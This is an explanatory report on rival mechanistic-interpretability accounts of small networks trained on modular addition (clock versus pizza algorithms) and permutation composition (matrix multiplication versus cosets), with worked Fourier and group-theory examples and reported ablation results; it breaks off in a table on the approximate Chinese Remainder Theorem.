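# Rival accounts of the algorithms inside small trained networks: clock and pizza, representations and cosets

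## The task, the networks and the mathematics used to read them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what procedure the network carries out. Training fixes the weights, and the network computes new activations for every input. Some researchers study very small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. These tasks can be described completely and the networks are small enough to examine in full, so researchers might expect to agree on what procedure a network carries out.

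Researchers disagree about which algorithms small networks use to do addition with remainders. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyzed one such network and described an algorithm built on trigonometric identities. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks, reported that some of them run a different algorithm, and put the trained models online. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of these models, one for each supposed algorithm, and concluded that both run the same one.

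A second disagreement concerns networks that combine permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that these networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the trivial case of one-by-one matrices. It argued that the networks sort permutations into subsets called cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reported structure that both earlier papers had overlooked. In this report, a *reading* is any such account of a network's algorithm.

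### Modular addition, and why correct answers settle nothing

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. The numbers run from 0 to p−1 and then start again, like the hours on a clock face. With p = 12, 8 + 6 gives 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

Zhong and colleagues use p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs. They trained each network on a random 80% of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and discarded any run that scored below 100% on the test pairs. Anyone can run all 3,481 pairs through such a network, but if it answers every one correctly, the answers can't show which algorithm it uses. Zhong and colleagues note this about their own two algorithms, the clock and the pizza, which both give perfect accuracy and differ only in their internal computation.

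Researchers therefore need evidence other than the network's final answers. They can examine its weights and activations, measure how strongly it favours the right answer on different pairs, or deliberately damage one part of it and see what changes.

The permutation task is similar but larger. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. Chughtai and colleagues trained their networks on 40% of these pairs. Stander and colleagues also studied six objects, which have 720 rearrangements and 518,400 ordered pairs.

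### The networks

Every network in these disputes takes two inputs and gives a score, called a *logit*, to each candidate answer. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.

The network receives each input as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for each possible input, filled with zeros except for a 1 in the place for that input. Multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights selects one column of the matrix. That column is the input's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the input in the rest of the network. One-hot vectors don't encode the order of the numbers, such as 8 coming after 7, so if a trained network's embeddings follow that order, it came from training.

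What happens after the embedding depends on the architecture, and there are two main families.

The first is the one-layer transformer. The network of Nanda and colleagues (p = 113) reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, each embedded as 128 numbers. An attention layer then lets the vector at one position take in the vectors at the others, each multiplied by a weight that the network calculates from the tokens. The result passes to a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs to get its *pre-activation*, then applies a non-linearity, here ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the neurons' outputs into logits. The default network of Zhong and colleagues has the same width, but it reads only a and b and gives its answer at the second token.

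Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with *constant attention*, in which every attention weight is fixed at one. Attention then only adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through fixed linear maps, so ReLU is the only non-linear step. With trainable attention, the layer can multiply two input-dependent quantities, because the attention weights and the vectors they multiply both depend on the inputs. The two sides disagree about whether trained networks use this ability.

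The second family does without attention. Chughtai and colleagues used it for permutations, and Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues kept it. It has separate embeddings for the left and the right input, because the order of two permutations matters, and a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. No non-linearity stands between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so the two collapse into one step. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the logit for answer z on inputs x and y is

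logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) )

where i runs over the neurons. Each neuron comes down to three lists: one number for every possible left input, one for every right input, and one for every answer. With 120 permutations and 128 neurons that makes 46,080 numbers, plus the biases. The whole dispute over permutation networks is about the pattern in lists like these.

Chughtai and colleagues say they left attention out because it had made no practical difference in the earlier modular-addition network and their algorithm does not need it. This is in tension with Zhong and colleagues' account, in which attention supplies the multiplication in the clock algorithm.

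Networks trained on these tasks often show *grokking*, meaning they fit the training examples perfectly early on and only much later begin to get unseen examples right. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, the improvement on unseen examples came after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

### Waves on the numbers 0 to p−1

The basic tool for analysing a modular-addition network is the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves. On the numbers 0 to p−1, a wave has the form cos(2πkn/p), where n is the number and k, the *frequency*, is the number of full cycles between 0 and p. The frequency must be a whole number so that the wave joins up with itself when p−1 wraps around to 0. Shifting the wave by an angle, its *phase*, gives the other waves of that frequency. For example, a sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn.

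Frequencies k and p−k give identical cosines, so p = 59 has only 29 distinct frequencies, and p = 113 has 56. For p = 59, a constant, 29 cosines and 29 sines make 59 functions, just enough to write any list of 59 values as a weighted sum in exactly one way. The transform measures how much of a given wave a list contains by multiplying the list by the wave, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The total is large if the list rises and falls in step with the wave, and otherwise the products cancel.

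A cosine and a sine of the same frequency k give the coordinates of a point on a circle. As n goes from 0 to p−1, the point travels round the circle k times. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks uses the frequency k = 17 with p = 59, so each step from n to n + 1 moves the point 17/59 of a turn. Seven steps move it 119/59 of a turn, or 1/59 more than two full turns. The nearest neighbours of 0 on this circle are therefore 7 and 52, rather than 1 and 58. A plot of such a network's values against n in the usual order would zigzag rapidly, but reordering the numbers in steps of seven would turn the zigzags into one smooth wave.

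Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find a neuron's frequency by recording its pre-activation for every pair (a, b) in a 59 × 59 table and applying a two-dimensional version of the transform. They assign the neuron the frequency with the largest share of the result. They then study all the neurons with the same frequency as one object.

The same method works on embeddings. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to their p = 113 network, the embedding had noticeable weight at only 6 of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of only 5 of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In a network with random weights, the embedding would be spread over all 56.

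*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues among others. But by a strict measure of circularity, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and they also found embeddings that form lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The clock and pizza accounts both concern the circular networks, and they disagree about what the network does with the two points on the circle.

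### Groups and cosets, with a triangle

Describing permutations requires group theory, which is more general than the mathematics of waves. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

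The smallest group in which order matters is S3, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. They are the identity, three swaps that each exchange two corners, and two rotations by a third of a turn. One rotation sends corner 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Swapping corners 1 and 2 and then applying this rotation has the same effect as swapping 1 and 3, but rotating first has the same effect as swapping 2 and 3.

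A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group. The two symmetries that leave corner 3 in place, the identity and the swap of corners 1 and 2, form a subgroup H. Multiplying every element of H by one fixed element g gives a *coset* of H. Multiplying on the left means applying g last, so every element of a left coset sends corner 3 to the same place, because H never moves it. Multiplying on the right means applying g first, so every element of a right coset brings the same corner to place 3. The last column of the table gives a number called the character, which the next part explains.

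| Symmetry | Left coset of H: where corner 3 goes | Right coset of H: which corner comes to place 3 | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rotation 1→2→3→1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Rotation 1→3→2→1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The left cosets and the right cosets each divide the group into three pairs, but not into the same pairs. The first rotation shares its left coset with the swap of 1 and 3, and its right coset with the swap of 2 and 3. The identity and the two rotations also form a subgroup, but its left and right cosets are the same. There are only two, the subgroup itself and the set of three swaps.

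The same ideas apply to S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects. The subgroup that fixes one object has 24 elements and five left cosets, one for each place where that object can end up.

### Representations and characters

A *representation* assigns each group element a square matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For S3, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the three entries of a vector as the symmetries shuffle the triangle's corners. A vector with three equal entries stays the same under every shuffle, so that direction does not help distinguish the elements and can be removed. On the remaining plane, the six elements act as 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. No line through the origin stays in place under all six, so the plane cannot be split further.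 A representation that cannot be split into smaller ones is called *irreducible*, or an *irrep*.

The *character* of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a permutation matrix, the trace is the number of corners that stay in place, which is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a rotation. The redundant direction contributes 1 to each trace, so removing it leaves 2 for the identity, 0 for each of the three swaps and −1 for each of the two rotations.

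S3 has two more irreps, both one-dimensional. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element. The sign irrep assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and −1 to the swaps. The squares of the dimensions of the three irreps, 1 + 1 + 4, add up to 6, the number of elements in S3. S5 has seven irreps, the largest of which uses 6 × 6 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues base their interpretation on the fact that a character never exceeds the number of rows in its matrix, and equals that number only when the matrix is the identity. In the two-dimensional irrep of S3, only the identity element has character 2, so the character can test whether a product of elements is the identity.

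### Modular addition as a group

The numbers 0 to p−1 also form a group under modular addition, called the cyclic group. Its elements correspond to the rotations of a regular polygon with p corners. The number n represents a rotation by n/p of a full circle, and adding two numbers means doing one rotation after the other.

For odd p its irreps, apart from the trivial one, are all two-dimensional. Irrep number k gives n the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle 2πkn/p:

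| | |
|---|---|
| cos(2πkn/p) | −sin(2πkn/p) |
| sin(2πkn/p) | cos(2πkn/p) |

The entries are the waves of frequency k, and the character is 2cos(2πkn/p). As with frequencies, k and p−k count as one, which again leaves 29 for p = 59. A neuron with frequency 17 belongs to irrep 17. The Fourier transform sorts a list of values by irrep, and a generalised version does the same for functions on S5. Stander et al. and Chughtai et al. both used this kind of analysis on their networks and found that the weights concentrate on a few irreps, but they disagree about why.

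Cosets carry over less well to addition modulo a prime. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the example of p = 6, where the pairs {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets because each contains the numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 3. But the size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group, so the cyclic groups of prime sizes 59 and 113 have no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group. A network that adds modulo 59 therefore has no useful cosets to track. McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition to include *approximate cosets*, which are runs of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency, such as 0, 7 and 14 on the circle of frequency 17 when the modulus is 59.

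## The case for two algorithms in modular addition: the clock and the pizza

A network with circular embeddings places its inputs a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/p and k is the frequency. The correct answer is on the same circle at the angle w(a + b). The clock algorithm finds it by adding the two angles. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint.

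Nanda and colleagues described the clock under the name Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues renamed it the clock when they proposed the pizza as a rival. Later work has kept the name, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies it to networks that multiply modulo p, where discrete logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

### Adding angles

With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, and 2 is at 60°.

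The embedding holds the coordinates of each point, not its angle, so the network needs a way to get from the coordinates of the two points to those of their sum. Trigonometry supplies one:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.866) and the point for 6 is (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60°. Every term on the right-hand side of the formulas is a product of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. ReLU and fixed linear maps can't compute such products exactly, so the clock needs another source of multiplication.

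The logit for a candidate answer c is then

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last matrix can store them as weights. The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves eliminates it. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.962), but frequency 52 gives it −0.651. The network adds the waves of all its key frequencies, and only the right answer is at the peak of every wave.

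### Evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues trained their p = 113 transformer on 30% of the pairs, then worked out what its weights compute. They multiplied its last two matrices to get a map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the network runs the clock, this map should contain only the patterns cos(wc) and sin(wc) for the five key frequencies, ten patterns in all. Those ten patterns reproduced the map with an error below 0.55% of its size.

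The strength of each pattern is set by a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so the ten sums should equal cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms of the sum were 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) and −43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which is close to 44 times the addition formula. The formula explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of each sum's variance across input pairs. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

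Individual neurons fit less tightly. A degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. These fits are to the neurons' outputs after ReLU, so they don't show where the products in the polynomial come from.

In each of the network's four attention heads, the weight on the token a is close to one half plus the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Heads 0 and 2, at frequencies 35 and 52, mostly apply these weights to embeddings of the same frequency, so they form the kind of products the clock needs. Heads 1 and 3 both vary at frequency 42, but in opposite directions, and they carry nearly the same content, so their variation cancels and together they only strengthen the five key frequencies.

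On this account, attention computes products at two of the five key frequencies, and ReLU has to compute them at the other three (14, 41 and 42). Nanda and colleagues say that both layers help compute these products, but they don't explain how a ReLU neuron multiplies.

They also altered the trained network and measured its loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss is near zero when the network gives almost all the probability to the right answer, and about 4.7 when it gives all 113 answers equal probability.

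| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network therefore depends almost entirely on the key frequencies. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, each used three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it.

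The reading also helped to explain grokking as a gradual process that ends in a sudden improvement on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities during training: the loss using only the key frequencies, and the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its examples and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it came to rely on them, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped only afterwards, while weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, was removing the memorised answers.

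### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues looked at what happens when attention cannot multiply. They compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model A has constant attention, and Model B has ordinary trainable attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. Model A is their example of the pizza and Model B their example of the clock. (One sentence at the start of the fourth section of *The Clock and the Pizza* has the two the wrong way round.)

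Constant attention adds the two embeddings. Up to a factor of two, that gives the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The sum formulas for cosines and sines show where it lies:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The bracket is a point on the circle at half the angle of the answer. The factor in front depends only on the difference between a and b, and it sets the midpoint's distance from the centre.

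For 8 and 6 with p = 12, the midpoint lies at 210°, at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is the position of 2. The pair 1 and 1 has the same sum modulo 12, but its midpoint is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling that angle also gives 60°, so the two opposite directions give the same answer.

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices, and the network must identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

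A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values. Call the midpoint's direction t and its distance from the centre r, so that its coordinates are r·cos t and r·sin t. The approximation is

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. The difference between the absolute values of the coordinates is therefore roughly r·cos 2t, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives roughly r·sin 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network never multiplies one input by the other.

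For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433). The two subtractions give 0.317 and 0.612, a point in the direction 63°. The nearest candidate is still 60°, so the answer is 2.

The last step is the same as in the clock: the network compares the doubled direction with the direction of each candidate c. The logit is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The extra factor doesn't change which answer has the highest logit unless it is zero.

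It is zero for 1 and 7, which sit directly opposite each other at 30° and 210°. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The pair 2 and 8 and the pair 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, so no later step can tell the three pairs apart, even though their sums are 8, 10 and 0.

When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. With p = 59, the midpoint of a pair can be as little as about 0.027 from the centre, so small errors elsewhere in the network can outweigh the signal.

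Using several circles fixes most of this. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite on the circle of frequency 17. On the other two circles, their midpoints are 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre according to the formula, which is far enough to give a usable answer.

Zhong and colleagues also found what they call *accompanying pizzas*. For each main circle, Model A's embedding contained another with twice the frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. With p = 12, the numbers 1 and 7 both land on 60°, so their midpoint is at 60° too, at full distance from the centre. The direction opposite to 60° is 240°, the place of 8 on the original circle, and 8 is the right answer. The accompanying pizza's logit is therefore

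−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

with w still belonging to the main circle. It is strongest where the main pizza fails. For pairs close together on the main circle it favours the wrong answer, so it has to stay weaker than the main pizza there.

These extra circles contributed little in the trained Model A. They reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and removing them lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. They mattered slightly more early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing such a circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles form to compensate for weaknesses in the main pizzas and that weight decay later makes them fade.

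### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues looked for differences in how the logits respond to the inputs. They turned two such differences into measurements.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding of a is a list of how fast the logit changes as each number in the embedding changes. Zhong and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients for a and b, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They averaged this over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

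A pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each are equal. In a clock, the effect of changing a depends on b. The two gradients of the clock's logit have an angle of w(a−b) between them, and the cosine of that angle averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

Model A's score follows almost entirely from its architecture. Constant attention gives the neurons only the sum of the two embeddings, apart from a direct path that carries the second embedding past the attention layer. The score rules out the clock, but any other algorithm in that network would score nearly the same. An ideal clock would score zero, and Model B scores noticeably higher. With 100 samples, chance would account for a deviation of only about 0.07.

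**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on the difference a−b between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues grouped the input pairs by a−b, averaged the standard deviations of this logit within the groups, and divided the result by its standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal pizza algorithm, this logit depends only on a−b, so it is constant within each group and the ratio is 0. A ratio near 1 means that a−b has almost no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

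An ideal clock has no defined score, because its correct logit is the same for every pair and the ratio is zero divided by zero. A high score for a real network depends on how its imperfections are distributed. In Model B, the imperfections varied with the sum a+b, which Zhong and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that the network adds the angles almost without error and that the imperfections come from the last step, which compares the result with the candidates.

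They treat scores up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and higher scores as typical of the clock. When the two measurements conflict, they use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later computed both measurements for every combination of a, b and c and found that the scores of networks with constant attention overlap substantially with those of networks with trainable attention.

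In a more direct test, Zhong and colleagues altered the networks. They first found the principal components of the embeddings, which are the perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most. In both models, successive pairs of components formed circles. The researchers then deleted everything in the embedding except one or more of these circles, which they call *circle isolation*.

With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b, as the pizza predicts for points on opposite sides of the circle. Three circles brought it to 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three, and its accuracy did not depend on a−b. This is better evidence than the gradients, because the pizza predicts which pairs should fail and they did. (The 91.4% sits oddly with the 99.7% that Model A reached without its accompanying circles. Zhong and colleagues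 don't reconcile the two figures.)

They also compared Model A's logits with the two formulas, one isolated circle at a time and over all 59 × 59 × 59 values:

| Circle | Clock formula explains | Pizza formula explains |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The clock and pizza formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), so each explains much of the other. For logits that follow the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula explains 8/π² of the variance, or about 81%, and the same holds the other way round. The clock formula's 75% therefore does not imply that Model A is three-quarters clock. The pizza formula's 99% is the evidence for the pizza, because that formula would explain only about 81% of the variance in logits from an exact clock.

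By the same arithmetic, the clock formula could explain only 81% of the variance in the logits of a pure pizza network with the same frequencies as the network of Nanda and colleagues. It explained 95% in their network, which favors the clock over a pure pizza. Their ablations distinguish the two algorithms less well. Loss fell when they kept only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms, but it would probably fall in a pizza network too, because this ablation would remove the distance factor and leave a clock, with no weak pairs.

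### The pizza in the weights, and how Zhong and colleagues define it

The measurements so far use embeddings and logits but not the neurons in between. Zhong and colleagues examined those neurons in one network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two hidden layers.

The ReLU in the second of these layers did nothing useful. Removing it kept accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. That left a single layer of ReLU neurons. Most of them handled only one circle, so the network ran several instances of the pizza algorithm in parallel with little interference.

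Zhong and colleagues wrote out all 44 neurons for one circle, with their weights. Each neuron takes a different weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The researchers fed in points from all round the circle, multiplied each neuron's output by its weight for one output direction, and added up the results. The total was close to 8·cos(2t + 2), where t is the direction of the input point. This wave completes two cycles while the input goes round once, so the neurons do double the angle.

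The network does this with 44 differently oriented neurons instead of the four absolute values in the textbook version. Later work treats such a sum as a numerical approximation to an integral.

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues say that the defining feature of a pizza is its output pattern, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in the logits, so a network can count as a pizza without a circuit of this kind. They justify this with a short lemma. Any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that is unchanged by swapping a and b equals cos(w(a−b)/2) multiplied by some function of a+b.

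So a network that adds its embeddings has the distance factor in its output if its later steps preserve the factor. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU is not guaranteed to do this, but they found the pattern in the networks they trained. The definition lets them classify networks automatically, without tracing the weights of each one. But "pizza" then covers every circuit with the same output pattern, so two networks with that label may differ inside.

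### Which networks become clocks and which become pizzas

Model A and Model B differ only in their attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between. They introduced an *attention rate* α and replaced each matrix of attention weights M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. Attention is constant at α = 0 and ordinary trainable attention at α = 1.

In one set of runs, the width (the length of the embedding) stayed at 128 and the attention rate α took random values between 0 and 1. The circular networks were pizzas at low attention rates and clocks at high ones, with a clear transition between them. In another set, the width also varied, from 32 to 512, and the transition occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks. The boundary between pizzas and clocks was nearly a straight line.

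To draw it, they classified runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, a looser limit than the 0.4 they give elsewhere.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the pattern to a competition between attention and the linear layers. A higher attention rate gives attention more influence and favours the clock. Extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because their outputs become longer vectors while each attention weight remains a single number.

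If this explanation is right, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with full attention. To test this, they trained networks of width 1,024 at α = 1. After several tries, one had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, well inside the pizza range. Trainable attention therefore makes the clock algorithm more likely at ordinary widths but doesn't guarantee it.

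During one training run of a network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared. Zhong and colleagues think that some trained networks are hybrids that use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

The transition persisted under several changes to the set-up: replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smoother non-linearity; giving the two inputs separate embeddings; and adding an equals sign as a third token, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Both kinds of network appeared each time, with a similar boundary between them.

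Networks without attention are harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues trained a version with a single hidden layer, joining the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them. Distance irrelevance was very high, although nothing in the network could multiply the inputs as attention does. The logits of an isolated circle resembled a clock's but did not match them, and they left these networks for later study.

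Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained two-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 31, also with the inputs side by side. They varied the learning rule, which is how training turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced logits of the clock's form rather than the pizza's, with distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. A clock-like score is therefore poor evidence that a network used attention to multiply.

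The phase diagram also includes only the 34.31% of one-layer transformers that had circular embeddings. The share with circular embeddings was 9.95% for two-layer transformers, 11.55% for three-layer ones and 6.08% for four-layer ones. When Zhong and colleagues plotted all the one-layer runs without this filter, the diagram was noisier.

How much this matters depends on which networks the filter removes. The filter takes the first four principal components of the embedding, finds how much of each a single wave can account for, and averages the four shares. A network counts as circular if the average is at least 99.5%, and Models A and B both score about 99.8%. This threshold excludes some networks that contain circles. For example, if two circles are nearly equal in size, the principal components can mix their frequencies, which lowers the score even though both circles are intact.

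Some of the excluded networks, especially those with low attention rates, still had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues did not work out what algorithms the other excluded networks use.

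## The case that clock and pizza networks run one algorithm

In two 2025 papers, researchers based mostly at McGill University dispute that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas follow one overall strategy, though they accept that the two may carry it out differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, go further and argue that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention build the same internal shapes. They also argue that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

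### The simple neuron

Both papers start from the neurons' pre-activations. A *simple neuron* has the pre-activation

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where w = 2πk/p as before, φ is the neuron's phase for the input a, and ψ is its phase for b. This is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no product of the two. The neuron's output weight for each candidate answer c is a third wave of the same frequency, proportional to cos(wc + φ + ψ).

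With p = 12 and frequency 1 again, a neuron whose waves peak at a = 8 and b = 6 has its largest output weight at c = 2, the right answer for that pair. For a = 9 and b = 6, the neuron is slightly less active but still adds most to the logit for 2, although the right answer is 3. A single neuron is therefore only roughly right, and the network needs many neurons with different phases to offset one another's errors.

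McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, training ten networks at each point on a grid of learning rates and weight decays. In the first layer, the simple-neuron model, which uses only first-degree waves, fitted closely in every architecture. Replacing the real neurons with their fitted waves left accuracy at 100% over much of the grid. In networks without attention, first-degree waves were enough at every depth. In transformers, the layers after the first also contained second-degree waves, such as cos(w(a+b)), which expand into products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

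Even the first layer has exceptions. Some neurons carry a little of a second frequency, though this second frequency fades as the layer grows from 512 to 16,384 neurons. In about a quarter of the runs, some neurons mixed several frequencies. In one network that McCracken and colleagues examined closely, deleting a whole cluster of these mixed neurons barely changed accuracy.

McCracken and colleagues' first-degree fits describe what enters the ReLU, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted second-degree polynomials to what comes out of it. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, although Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues present them as a contrast in a short workshop paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*.

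A calculation not found in these papers suggests that both fits can be right. When x and y are spread evenly over the circle, a second-degree polynomial in their sines and cosines explains about 98.6% of the variance of ReLU(cos x + cos y). A layer of simple neurons would therefore pass Nanda and colleagues' 85% threshold. This close fit would also explain how ReLU neurons can supply the products that attention doesn't.

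### Approximate cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues call the shared strategy the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The exact theorem splits a sum modulo a large number into sums modulo its factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can proceed as follows:

1. Add the remainders after division by 7, which are 1 and 2. The answer leaves remainder 3, as do thirteen of the numbers from 0 to 90.
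2. Add the remainders after division by 13, which are 11 and 12. The total is 23, so the answer leaves remainder 10, as do seven of the numbers from 0 to 90.
3. Find the number in both sets. Only 10 qualifies, and 50 + 51 − 91 is indeed 10.

Both sets are cosets. A neuron can pick out the first with a wave of frequency 13. This wave repeats every seven numbers, so it has the same value at all thirteen members.

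A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so a neuron can only pick out an approximate coset, a run of neighbours on the circle of its frequency. Several such runs can still isolate one answer. Modulo 11, for example, the sum of 8 and 6 is 3. The run centred on 3 is {2, 3, 4} at frequency 1, {7, 3, 10} at frequency 3 and {1, 3, 5} at frequency 5, so only 3 belongs to all three.

In the simplest model, the network finds this overlap by adding up the clock's logit, cos(w(a+b−c)), for each frequency:

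| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.96 | −0.26 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.42 | −0.96 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 0 and 6 | −0.14 | 0.42 | −0.65 | −0.38 |
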